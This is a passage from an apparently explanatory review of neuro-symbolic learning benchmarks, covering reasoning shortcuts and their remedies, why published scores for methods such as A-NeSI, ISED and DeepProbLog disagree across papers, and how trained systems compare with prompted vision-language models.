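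This choice of cases makes Scallop look worse than a random sample would. If Gemini extracts the right symbols from a story and the program still gives a wrong answer, Scallop can only reach the right answer with wrong symbols, so every such case counts against it. The figures partly measure faults in the program. They also leave out the examples that both systems got right, where Scallop's symbols may be much better. On CLUTRR, the selected cases are at most 24 per cent of the questions, because Gemini answered the rest correctly.

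The test may also be very strict on CLEVR, where an average scene has six or seven objects with four properties each. If a match requires every property to be right, a model with 98 per cent symbol accuracy would match only about 59 per cent of scenes.

### What ten people saw in the leaves

For the leaf study, Stein and colleagues also required Scallop and Gemini to disagree about the feature. They sampled 15 cases each for margin, shape and texture and hired ten people through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, to judge all 45. Each question described the feature, showed a small drawing and asked whether Scallop's prediction was right. "Yes" always counted as agreeing with Scallop and "No" as agreeing with Gemini, although the participants didn't know this. They took about eight seconds per question.

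| Feature | Agreement between people (kappa) | Answers that called Scallop wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.34 | 60% |
| Margin | 0.32 | 59% |
| Texture | 0.05 | 47% |

Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was weak for margin and shape and almost absent for texture. The sample was also only 15 pictures, so 60 per cent is nine pictures, hardly more than half.

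The study supports the conclusion that people often can't confirm, from the photograph, the features that led Scallop to the right species. It can't show how often Scallop misreads leaves in general, because it included no leaves that both systems identified and no features on which they agreed. It also can't show that Gemini's readings were right, since a participant who thought both systems were wrong would also have answered "No". And by choosing leaves that Gemini got wrong, the researchers probably included many for which the tree itself is wrong.

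### Labels, reconstruction and a second task

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, along with two remedies that need no labels. The first, reconstruction, makes the system redraw the image from its predicted symbol and a description of the handwriting, which should stop it from merging different digits. The second, an entropy term, rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. The table shows symbol F1 scores in per cent.

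| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
| Some labels | 0.1 | 0.2 | 21.5 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| Labels and entropy | 88.0 | 98.6 | 41.5 |
| All three | 96.2 | 98.5 | 47.2 |

No single remedy was enough, and the best combination depended on the method. Reconstruction can't rule out a one-to-one shortcut, because the digits all stay distinct. A system that calls every 2 a 3 and every 3 a 2 can still learn to redraw both. MNIST-EvenOdd has one such shortcut. In MNIST-Half, both shortcuts merge digits, so perfect reconstruction would rule them out.

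Symbol labels can also make answers worse. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's symbol F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 per cent, but its answer F1 fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had marked the necessary symbols as absent in many examples.

Training on a second task with the same symbols can work very well. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of digits, its symbol F1 was 0.0 per cent with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both. Products would also solve the even-and-odd example, since 2 + 5 equals 3 + 4 but 2 × 5 doesn't equal 3 × 4. A sum and a product together determine which two digits are present, so a digit that occurs with two different partners can be identified as the one both pairs share. But someone has to find a suitable second task and collect its answers.

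In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), Andolfi and Giunchiglia try to learn the right symbols from very few labels by using prototypes, typical examples with which the network compares new inputs. They report large improvements in symbol quality on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA. Their theoretical argument assumes that inputs with the same symbol form clusters in the network's internal representation. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

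### More sums for MNIST-Half

Adding training sums can also remove shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested this with MatLP, which encodes the rules as a matrix and connects each network output to one logical statement. MatLP read 41.1 per cent of the digits correctly when trained on the four original sums of MNIST-Half. This rose to 68.3 per cent when they added 0 + 2 = 2, and to 99.5 per cent when they also added 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 per cent in all three tests. Takemura and Inoue attribute the difference to how each method connects the network to the rules.

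The arithmetic of the task suggests that a shortcut does not explain DeepProbLog's score of 0.2 per cent. Every reading of the images that fits the original sums gets 0 and 1 right, and these two digits make up 41 per cent of the test images. A shortcut would therefore produce a score like MatLP's first one, and DeepProbLog's is far too low. A network that misreads nearly every 0 gets 0 + 0 = 0 wrong, so something else must have gone wrong in training.

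Once the data include 0 + 2 = 2, no shortcuts remain, because 0 determines 2, and 2 determines 3 and 4. MatLP's 68.3 per cent at that stage also reflects incomplete learning. The experiment shows that some methods make good use of additional sums, but not that DeepProbLog is especially prone to shortcuts.

### Reporting several possible readings

Developers who can't remove a shortcut can at least make the system report its uncertainty. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for this called COCOCO. It gives a set of possible answers and a set of possible readings instead of one of each. It uses examples with known answers and symbols to decide how large the sets must be to contain the truth with a chosen probability. Then it drops every reading whose answer is not in the answer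 set, and every answer that none of the readings would produce.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's single best reading had both digits right only 13 per cent of the time. To include the true pair 90 per cent of the time, the initial set of readings had to contain all 100 pairs of digits. COCOCO reduced the set to about 12 pairs on average, while still including the true pair 90 per cent of the time.

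Since the initial set excluded nothing, the remaining 12 pairs are those that fit the one or two most likely sums. COCOCO thus shows that the network hasn't learned the digits, but doesn't teach it them. It also needs some labelled symbols to set the size of the sets. In these experiments, the labels came from a fifth of the test data.

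## Why does the same method score differently in different papers?

Researchers often run different experiments under the same name. They may train for longer, use fewer examples, set a different time limit or measure something else. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between rival methods. A few contradictions have no known cause. The table shows six pairs of published scores in per cent.

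| Method and task | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI, Add-4 | 65.8 (Valentin and colleagues) | 92.6 (van Krieken and colleagues) |
| ISED, formulas | 2.3 (Stein and colleagues) | 97.3 (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) |
| ISED, Sum-16 | 8.1 (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | 73.5 (Choi and colleagues) |
| REINFORCE, leaves | 40.2 (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | 79.6 (Valentin and colleagues) |
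| Scallop, Add-4 | timed out (Valentin and colleagues) | 92.3 (Jiao and colleagues) |
| MatLP, digits in Add-1 | 88.5 (Takemura and Inoue) | 95.4 (Takemura and Inoue) |

### A-NeSI and a short training run

The A-NeSI scores differ because one team trained it for much longer. Van Krieken and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data, with an update after every 16 examples. When Valentin and colleagues tested DPNL on digit sums in 2026, they trained it for a single pass on Add-2 to Add-4, with an update after every two examples, and gave A-NeSI similar settings. With the usual 7,500 training sums for Add-4, A-NeSI gets about 46,900 updates under van Krieken's settings and 3,750 under Valentin's.

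If digit errors are independent, getting 65.8 per cent of sums right corresponds to reading 94.9 per cent of digits correctly, and 92.6 per cent of sums corresponds to 99.0 per cent of digits. The digit reader in the rerun was probably not fully trained. Valentin and colleagues trained every method for longer on Add-8, and A-NeSI scored 70.2 per cent there, higher than on Add-4 even though each sum has twice as many digits. They print A-NeSI's original scores below their own and describe the gap as a difference in data efficiency under a short training budget, not a limit on what A-NeSI can reach.

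DPNL's scores need the same caution:

| Method | Add-2 | Add-3 | Add-4 | Add-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.2 | timed out |
| DPNL, with a timer | 91.2 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 72.3 |
| A-NeSI, best version | 89.5 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

The version with a timer keeps two bounds on the probability of the right answer. The lower bound counts only the readings it has confirmed, and the upper bound also includes those it hasn't checked yet. It can stop at any time, and the exact probability always lies between the two bounds.

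Exact methods all compute the same probabilities, so with the same network and enough training they should reach similar accuracy. Derkinderen and colleagues got 91.8 per cent on Add-4 with exact inference, and Schellhorn, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2026), in *NeSyCat Torch*, got 92.0 per cent with another exact system. DPNL's 83.2 per cent therefore reflects its single pass through the data more than its inference.

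### ISED on formulas and long sums

Stein and colleagues do not explain ISED's score of 2.3 per cent on formulas, and they report it without an error bar. Three of the five authors had also worked on ISED, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the method.

The task was different, though. The original data set includes 1,000 single-digit formulas, which work as labelled digits, while Stein and colleagues used formulas of exactly five symbols. If they also trained without shorter formulas, ISED had almost nothing to learn from at first. It doesn't use the rule that digits and operators alternate, which only 3 per cent of random five-symbol strings follow. Scallop does use the rule, and scored 96.6 per cent on the same task. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it, and a single failed run or a wrong setting would fit them too.

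On leaf classification, by contrast, Stein and colleagues list 82.3 ± 4.1 per cent for ISED and 81.1 ± 3.5 for Scallop, the same averages and spreads as the 2024 paper. They probably copied these scores, so the agreement shouldn't count as a replication.

The scores on Sum-16 are harder to reconcile. Solko-Breslin and colleagues got only 8.1 per cent with their own method, ISED, even with 1,600 samples per training example. Choi and colleagues later got 73.5 per cent with it. IndeCateR's score rose similarly, from 5.2 to 83.0 per cent, but Choi and colleagues may have used IndeCateR+, a variant for larger inputs, and called it IndeCateR. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also tested that variant, and it scored 83.5 per cent. ISED has no such variant that could explain its higher score.

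A method can also fail if it uses too few samples. On Sum-8, IndeCateR got 5.4 per cent with 80 samples per example and 89.6 per cent with 800. ISED got about 87 per cent with either number.

### The softmax correction

In an earlier version of their paper, Solko-Breslin and colleagues reported lower scores for REINFORCE and IndeCateR. They later replaced these with scores from the digit network in IndeCateR's own code, and explained the change in a footnote. Unlike ISED's network, this one has no softmax layer, a layer that converts raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The corrected version doesn't list the old scores, so it doesn't show how large the correction was.

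Solko-Breslin and colleagues say that IndeCateR's sampling procedure works best without the layer, but not why. A likely reason is that the sampling code applies a softmax of its own. Suppose the network is certain of a digit and its softmax layer gives that digit 1 and the other nine 0. A second softmax would turn the 1 into

e / (e + 9) ≈ 0.23

The sampler would then draw the right digit at most 23 per cent of the time, and both digits of a Sum-2 example about 5 per cent. Its samples would stay close to random however much the network learned.

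Before the correction, two of the baselines scored lower because they were tested with a network that suited ISED. The correction changed the baselines' standing. In the current results, ISED has the best score on eight of the 16 tasks, REINFORCE on three and IndeCateR on one.

The softmax layer does not explain why REINFORCE's accuracy on leaf classification differs between papers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues reported 40.2 per cent, which should already be the better of two results, because they removed the layer for REINFORCE only where this improved its accuracy. Valentin and colleagues then ran the published ISED code and got 79.6 per cent for REINFORCE. The accuracy of each of the five other methods they reran with this code changed by less than 7 percentage points.

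Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the jump either. The 2024 paper gives a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points over ten runs, which is impossible with 110 test pictures. The smallest nonzero standard deviation, with nine runs scoring the same and the tenth differing by one picture, is about 0.3 points. The printed value is probably a fraction, meaning 8 percentage points, but the jump is still almost five times as large. Someone may have changed the code or a setting between the two experiments. Valentin and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

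### Training examples, batches and pretraining

Published scores for DeepProbLog on Add-2 range from 87.2 to 95.6 per cent, although all come from exact inference. The lowest came from training on 1,500 sums. Valentin and colleagues got 91.0 per cent with their short training run. Van Krieken and colleagues reported 95.2 per cent with 15,000 sums, and Derkinderen and colleagues got 95.6 per cent with their faster reimplementation.

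Schellhorn and colleagues compare three methods at two training sizes. With ten times as many training sums, accuracy on Add-2 rises from 89.7 to 95.7 per cent for NeSyCat Torch, from 88.4 to 95.4 for Logic Tensor Networks and from 87.2 to 95.2 for DeepProbLog. At either size, the methods are at most 2.5 points apart, so a table that mixed the two sizes could rank any of the three first.

Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, can matter even more when data is scarce. Naik and colleagues trained Scallop on only 100 Sum-3 examples, with and without CLIPPER, their method for discarding unlikely readings. CLIPPER compares images using either a separate network pretrained on photographs or the digit reader as it trains. The table shows the percentage of digits read correctly.

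| Batch size | Scallop | With CLIPPER, separate pretrained network | With CLIPPER, digit reader itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 53.5 | 41.7 | 68.0 |
| 64 | 43.5 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 128 | 33.9 | 39.8 | 53.3 |

Every run made 50 passes through the data, which gives 200 updates with batches of 32 but only 50 with batches of 128. Changing the batch size can lower Scallop's accuracy by about 20 points, as much as the largest improvement from CLIPPER. The pretrained version of CLIPPER lowers accuracy by 12 points with batches of 32 and raises it by 17 with batches of 64, the size that Naik and colleagues used in their main digit experiments. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of up to 22 points, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

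Pretraining can reverse a method's ranking. NASR scored 4.9 per cent on Sum-4, where it had to learn the digits from scratch, and was the worst of the methods that finished. On handwritten sudoku puzzles, where Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave every method a pretrained digit reader, NASR came first with 82.8 per cent.

### Time limits

Whether a method gets a "time-out" in a results table depends on the software, the computer and the chosen time limit as well as the method. In a single paper, Valentin and colleagues tested exact DPNL on Add-4 under two time limits. The method needs about 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example on this task, or roughly 13 hours for 7,500 examples. In the main experiment they allowed 24 hours, and it scored 83.2 per cent. In a later experiment they allowed four hours, and it timed out.

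Other teams define the time limit differently. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allowed ten seconds per test example, which DeepProbLog exceeded on Sum-4. Konathala and colleagues allowed five seconds per training example.

Scallop's results on Add-4 also depend on how the program represents addition. Valentin and colleagues' Scallop program first assembles each four-digit number and then adds the two numbers, so it has 100 million possible pairs to consider. They ran it without a graphics card, and it did not finish within 24 hours. Jiao and colleagues report that Scallop trained in 74 minutes on this task, so they probably used a program that adds column by column.

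Papers may repeat a time-out from an earlier paper even after the software that timed out has changed. Schellhorn and colleagues write that their system still runs on Add-4 "where DeepProbLog and LTN time out", but they took those time-outs from van Krieken and colleagues' paper. They also acknowledge that their speed comparison with Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) compares times from a newer graphics card with times from an older one.

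### Failed runs and tuning

Training from answers alone sometimes gets stuck, and papers treat stuck runs differently. The published score of 93.5 per cent for Logic Tensor Networks on Add-1 is the average of the best 10 of 15 runs. According to Schellhorn and colleagues, about one run in five gets stuck early. Using the same network, batch size and number of passes, they averaged all 15 runs of their own system and got 94.6 per cent.

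They describe the real gap as "a little larger" than these scores suggest, but it could be much larger. If three of the 15 runs had ended at 10 per cent, about what always guessing 9 would score, and the other 12 at 93.5 per cent, the average over all 15 would be 76.8 per cent. Logic Tensor Networks would then be nearly as accurate as NeSyCat Torch when training succeeds, but much less reliable.

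Including every run is more honest, but the average can still mislead. ISED scored 80.3 per cent on Sum-2 and 95.1 per cent on Sum-3, even though Sum-3 should be harder. The standard deviation on Sum-2 was 16 points, so a few bad runs probably pulled the average down. On Add-8, DPNL with a timer scored 72.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 26 points, while A-NeSI scored 70.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 2, so someone who could train only once might well prefer A-NeSI.

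Stuck runs might also explain why MatLP has two scores for the same task in one paper. Takemura and Inoue report that it read 88.5 per cent of digits correctly in one experiment and 95.4 per cent in another. They give only averages and don't discuss the difference.

Tuning can favour a new method because its developers know which settings matter. Valentin and colleagues chose DPNL's time limit per example after testing several values. On Add-4, accuracy was zero when the limit was too short and between 83 and 85 per cent when it was longer. Anyone who reran DPNL with too short a limit could conclude that it doesn't work. The paper's tuning plots show accuracy on the test set, which gives DPNL a small unfair advantage, though accuracy hardly changes once the limit is long enough.

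Solko-Breslin and colleagues favored the baselines in one respect, by training them for longer than ISED on short digit tasks. ISED got 10 passes, REINFORCE and IndeCateR got 50, and A-NeSI and NASR got 100. Extra training helps methods that learn slowly, but it can't make up for an unsuitable network, as the softmax correction shows.

### Digits right or sums right?

Most papers on these benchmarks report answer accuracy, but Naik and colleagues report symbol accuracy for CLIPPER and call it "classification accuracy". They report a symbol accuracy of 99.1 per cent for Scallop on Sum-4, which corresponds to about 96.3 per cent of sums correct if errors are independent. Other papers report 80.1 and 88.9 per cent of sums correct for Scallop on the same task. The remaining gap must come from training or from chance.

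On longer sums, a model with respectable symbol accuracy can get almost every answer wrong. Naik and colleagues report 73.4 per cent for Dolphin on Sum-30. A classifier with that accuracy on each digit would read all 30 correctly about once in 11,000 sums, although it would get the total right more often because misreadings sometimes cancel out.

On VQAR, a set of questions about photographs, the researchers got a lower score for Scallop than an earlier Scallop paper reported. They say this is because the earlier paper measured answers instead of symbols and used easier examples. In their version, each training example could be read in more than 100 ways on average.

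Dolphin's two scores on handwritten formulas also use different metrics. It got 99.2 per cent of answers right in its own paper and 22.7 per cent of symbols right in the CLIPPER paper. The different metrics make the gap look smaller than it is, because a system that misreads three quarters of the symbols will get hardly any seven-symbol formulas right.

### Networks without the program

Many papers include an ordinary neural network to show what the program contributes. In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue compared MatLP with four such networks on sums of two digits. All five had the same kind of digit reader and learned only from sums, but the ordinary networks had a trainable layer in place of the rules.

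| System | Digits read correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | 13.2 |
| Outer product and linear layer | 10.9 |
| Small multi-layer network | 9.0 |
| Self-attention layer | 8.6 |
| MatLP, with the rules of addition | 95.4 |

Takemura and Inoue conclude that effective learning from such weak labels needs outside knowledge, but their metric makes low scores almost inevitable without it. Without the rules, training does not determine which of a network's ten outputs should stand for a 3. The network could separate the digits perfectly, assign them to outputs arbitrarily and still predict every sum. A random assignment gets one digit in ten right on average, so the expected digit accuracy is 10 per cent, close to all four scores.

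The experiment therefore shows that the rules determine what the outputs mean. It doesn't show that the ordinary networks failed to learn sums, because the table doesn't include their accuracy on sums. Derkinderen and colleagues' ordinary network did learn to add two digits. To test whether a network has learned to separate the digits, researchers could match its outputs to the digits in the way that gives the fewest errors, then count those errors.

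The methods being compared also start with different information. MatLP receives the whole addition table, while the ordinary networks have to learn it from examples, so a gap between their scores measures how much the table helps rather than how well MatLP learns. Derkinderen and colleagues' network, which was trained with the rules as a penalty, is a fairer baseline because both sides were given the rules, and it still failed on longer numbers.

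Some comparisons give the neuro-symbolic system pretrained models as well as rules. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that ISED beat an ordinary network by 31 points at naming the type of room in a photograph. ISED's system used YOLOv8, a pretrained object detector, to find objects and GPT-4 to infer the room from them. The ordinary network was a seven-layer image classifier trained on 830 photographs, so much of the lead could come from the pretrained models. Comparisons on CLEVR have a similar problem, since some systems get labelled objects or correct programs and others don't.

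### Three ideas of a fair comparison

Recent papers differ in how they try to make comparisons fair. Valentin and colleagues gave methods a similar training budget on digit sums to make accuracies and reasoning times comparable. On Add-1, Schellhorn and colleagues instead matched their system to each rival, training one version with the network, batch size and number of passes through the training data used for Logic Tensor Networks, and another with those used for DeepProbLog. Takemura and Inoue used the same digit network, learning rate and five passes for every method, with the same batch size "where available".

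Testing every method with the same settings can still favour some of them. A-NeSI has to train additional networks before it can train the digit reader effectively, so a single pass through the training data puts it at a disadvantage. A fixed learning rate may suit one loss function and not another, which could partly explain why DeepProbLog scored 0.2 per cent in Takemura and Inoue's tests on MNIST-Half. Copying the settings used for a competing method avoids this problem for that method, but the new method may then not perform at its best.

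Derkinderen and colleagues' warning about different encodings of addition also applies here. Two teams can use the same network, data and training time and still give a method very different amounts of work if they encode addition differently.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

Researchers comparing learning methods should give every method the same examples, the same rules in the same encoding, and the same pretrained parts. They should also use the same digit network, except where a method needs a different final layer. If a method can't use the shared encoding, they should report its result separately, because the difference in score may come from how the rules were encoded.

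Each method should train until its accuracy on separate validation data stops improving, rather than for a fixed number of passes. Researchers should also plot accuracy against training time. For A-NeSI, this curve would show both the low score after one pass and the high score after 100. Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, also on validation data.

The results should include:

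- the exact task, including N, the mix of formula lengths and the number of training examples
- answer accuracy, and symbol accuracy wherever true symbols exist
- the score of every run, with a count of those that got stuck
- the time limit, the hardware and the time actually used
- which scores are new and which come from earlier papers

Before comparing a new method with an existing one, researchers should also try to reproduce the existing method's published score with its original settings. If ISED gets 97 per cent on the original formulas and 2 per cent on formulas of five symbols, the change of task probably caused the drop. If it scores poorly on both, something is wrong with the set-up.

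## Do trained systems still beat general models that are only prompted?

In May 2025, Stein and colleagues found that trained systems beat prompted general models at adding digits, evaluating formulas and identifying leaves, but did worse on CLUTRR and CLEVR. The general models they tested are now several generations old, and some of the gaps came more from the set-up than from training or prompting.

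### One program, two ways to read the symbols

The study compared two ways of supplying symbols to the same kind of program. In the first, a network learned to read the symbols through Scallop or ISED, with final answers as the training labels. In the second, a general model read the symbols from a short instruction and a few examples, without further training. Stein and colleagues call the second method neuro-symbolic prompting. A few earlier systems worked this way, including Vieira, which connects general models to Scallop.

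For Sum-5, the model received one digit at a time, with a prompt containing five labelled digits. It had to reply with a whole number from 0 to 9, and a program added up the replies. Formulas had separate prompts for digits and operators, so the model didn't have to decide which an image showed. For CLUTRR, the model had to name the relation between two people in a text and could reply "unknown". For CLEVR, it listed every object with its position, colour, shape, material and size. Leaf classification used three prompts, for margin, shape and texture, with 17 examples in total.

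These examples are labelled symbols, which the trained systems did not get. There are only a few, but someone has to write them, and the leaf features have no official labels to copy.

### The scores

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Scallop | ISED | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-5 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Formulas of five symbols | 96.6 | 2.3 | 71.0 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
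| Leaves | 81.1 | 82.3 | 50.9 (GPT-4o) |
| CLUTRR | 40.0 | – | 79.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
| CLEVR | 75.0 | – | 90.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |

The last column slightly overstates how well prompting works, because it shows the best result from up to 11 models on each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ran on all five tasks, beat Scallop by 36 percentage points on CLUTRR but by only 1.5 on CLEVR.

Adding five digits makes a small difference in reading accuracy look large. If misreadings are independent, GPT-4o read about 97.0 per cent of digits correctly and Scallop's network about 99.5 per cent, so a gap of 2.5 points per digit became 11.5 points per sum.

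The open models' formula scores probably don't measure how well they read formulas. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, got 25.0 per cent. InternVL2.5 78B got 83.0 per cent on Sum-5 but exactly zero on formulas. It would have got about 6 per cent if it had read the digits as well as it read MNIST digits and guessed every operator at random. More likely, the program couldn't use its replies, for example because the model wrote "x" where the program expected an asterisk.

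The prompted models may also have been tested on different leaf pictures from the trained systems. Gemini's score of 40.5 per cent can't come from the standard 110 test pictures, since 44 right answers would give 40.0 per cent and 45 would give 40.9. However, different pictures could hardly explain a gap of 31 points.

### What larger models changed

Qwen2.5-VL comes in three sizes, so it gives the clearest view of the effect of scale.

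| Reader | Sum-5 | Formulas | CLUTRR | CLEVR | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 7.5 | 1.5 | 56.0 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 59.5 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 79.0 | 25.0 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 39.0 |
| Scallop | 97.5 | 96.6 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 81.1 |

On Sum-5, the smallest model did hardly better than a program that always answers 22, which would be right 6 per cent of the time. The largest model came within 20 points of Scallop. Stein and colleagues conclude that training specialised readers brings diminishing returns, because the gap shrinks as general models get larger.

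Other models fit this trend less well. InternVL2.5 gained half a point on Sum-5 between its 38-billion- and 78-billion-parameter versions, and Llama 3.2 fell from 25.5 to 17.8 per cent on leaves as it grew from 11 to 90 billion parameters. Even for Qwen, the last tenfold increase in size added only 5.5 points on leaves. At that rate, Qwen would need nearly eight more tenfold increases to match Scallop. Size is probably not the main obstacle on leaves, because the decision tree can be wrong even when the model identifies the features correctly.

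### Weak opponents on CLUTRR and CLEVR

Prompted models won on the two benchmarks where Scallop scored low. On CLUTRR, Scallop scored 40.0 per cent in this study, and Mohsenvand quotes 61.0 per cent for DSR-LM, another trained system. Qwen scored 79.0 per cent, well above both, although the test stories may not be the same.

On CLEVR, a stronger trained system would have beaten the best prompted model. NS-CL reached 98.9 per cent, nearly nine points above that model, though it had help from labelled boxes. Scallop's developers had reported similar accuracy. The 75.0 per cent that the study reports for a trained system is therefore not the best that training can achieve on CLEVR, and the study gives no error bar for it.

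The results for prompted models were also incomplete. Some models can't draw a box around an object, so they have no CLEVR score, and the researchers ran GPT-4o on only two benchmarks to save money. A prompted model may therefore have been able to score higher on CLEVR even in 2025.

### Does training from scratch overfit?

Stein and colleagues argue that training on a small, specialised data set encourages a network to learn its peculiarities. In one of their Sum-5 examples, the last digit is unclear. They think it looks more like a 1, which is how Gemini read it, but Scallop's network read it as a 2, the official label. They suggest that the network may have memorised this image.

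If the image came from the test set, the network couldn't have memorised it. It had more likely learned how the people who wrote the MNIST digits form a 2, a skill that may still not generalise to other people's handwriting.

Adding 3 per cent Gaussian noise to the pictures changes every pixel by a small random amount. On formulas, this noise lowered the trained systems' accuracy by 21 points and the prompted models' accuracy by 6. On leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points respectively.

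Noise lowered the prompted models' scores less, but they also started lower. If the drops are subtracted from the best clean scores, the trained systems still lead by about 76 to 65 per cent on formulas and 71 to 45 per cent on leaves. The two losses on leaves were about equal as a proportion of those starting scores. On Sum-5, stronger noise pushed Scallop, a trained system, below Gemini. Scallop still led at small noise levels, according to an earlier version of the study, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025).

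The noise test is better evidence of fragility than of overfitting. A network trained only on clean digits can do badly on noisy ones even if it learned the clean ones perfectly, while general models have been trained on pictures of widely varying quality. The study doesn't report adding noise to the training images, a standard remedy that would have shown how much of the drop comes from the choice of training data rather than from training itself.

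A system trained on CLUTRR could also learn the benchmark's kinship conventions. In this comparison, though, the hand-written rules already contained those conventions, so the prompted models benefited from them too. General models can do very well on questions that need no conventions. Jwa and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, made no mistakes on the 330 questions whose labels hold for every real family, though these are all easy two-fact questions.

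### The program against reasoning in words

Stein and colleagues also tested whether a prompted model needs the program. They compared Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoning in words (chain-of-thought) with the same model extracting symbols for a program to process. On CLUTRR, accuracy with the program stayed high as questions required more steps, while chain-of-thought was less accurate. Chain-of-thought was also less accurate on CLEVR.

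Chen and Ma found in 2026 that newer models still lose accuracy on long chains, even with a program. They also sorted the errors that models made when reasoning in words. Wrong rules, such as a wrong answer to what a father's sister is, made up 43 to 49 per cent of errors in small models but only 16 per cent in GPT-5.4. Three quarters of GPT-5.4's errors came from failing to turn a relation around, for example by using "daughter" where the chain needed "father". So GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, mostly got the family rules right, and the program helped mainly by keeping track of each relation's direction.

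### Had the models seen the benchmarks before?

MNIST, CLEVR and CLUTRR have been public for years, so the pretraining data of general models may include them, perhaps with the answers. Stein and colleagues did not check for this. If it does, the models' scores would partly reflect familiarity with the tests rather than general ability.

The digit scores are evidence against thorough memorisation, since a model that remembered MNIST and its labels should read more than 97 per cent of the digits correctly. The 90.0 per cent on CLEVR is harder to judge. CLEVR and CLUTRR both come with software that generates new examples, so researchers could check whether accuracy drops on new scenes and stories.

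GPT-4 may be better at finding rules that are already familiar to it. In *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024), Cunnington, Law and colleagues asked it to work out the rule of a task from examples. It did well on digit addition but failed on a rarer task called E9P, where the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus 9 if the first is odd. For example, 4 and 7 give 7, while 3 and 7 give 16. Cunnington and colleagues think GPT-4 had seen few examples of E9P in pretraining, but the rule is also more complicated than addition, which could explain the failure just as well.

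### Fine-tuning a general model to read

The same paper introduced NeSyGPT, an approach between training from scratch and prompting. It further trains BLIP, a general model for pictures and text, on a small number of labelled images, with questions such as "which digit is this?". A separate program then learns the rules of the task from examples with known answers.

| Images | Labelled images | Read correctly (%) |
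|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 92.2 |
| MNIST digits | 1,000 | 97.5 |
| Playing cards | 52 | 98.3 |
| Playing cards | 520 | 100 |
| Crop leaves, 38 kinds of plant and disease | 380 | 88.3 |
| Crop leaves, 38 kinds of plant and disease | 3,800 | 98.7 |

A model fine-tuned on one labelled image per card identified 98.3 per cent of the cards correctly. NeurASP, which Rader and Russo trained on the totals of four cards, identified 86 per cent, though it was tested on different photographs. Fine-tuning did less well on digits. A model with 97.5 per cent digit accuracy would get about 88 per cent of Sum-5 examples right, which is roughly GPT-4o's level. Scallop got 97.5 per cent of them right without using any labelled digits.

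Cunnington and colleagues also tried CLEVR-Hans3, where BLIP had to list every object in a scene. After training on 70,000 CLEVR scenes, BLIP got the whole list right 93.4 per cent of the time, and NeSyGPT put 98.5 per cent of scenes in the right class. After training on 9,000 CLEVR-Hans scenes instead, BLIP got only 41.0 per cent of the lists right, but NeSyGPT still classified about 87 per cent of scenes correctly. A class depends on two objects, so errors in the rest of the list often don't affect the classification.

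Accuracy depends heavily on what the model is fine-tuned to do. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) studied how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B adds two handwritten numbers shown in pictures. They fine-tuned it only on the shortest version of the task, then tested it on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of correct sums.

| Method | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
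| Model gives the sum directly | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| The same, fine-tuned on sums | 79.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Model reads, a language model adds | 50.2 | 46.2 | 30.7 |
| Model reads, a program adds | 54.6 | 57.8 | 52.1 |
| The same, fine-tuned on reading digits | 86.5 | 68.3 | 53.1 |

Fine-tuning on sums nearly tripled accuracy on the short version but lowered it on the longer ones. The model had learned to answer three-digit problems without learning to add. Fine-tuning on reading improved accuracy at every length, though by only one point with seven digits.

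All the scores in this table are low for digit addition. Here the digits share one picture, so the model must locate as well as recognise them, while the standard benchmark supplies each digit as a separate image. A small network trained for the standard task could not use these pictures unless they were first cut up.

### When training is still worth it

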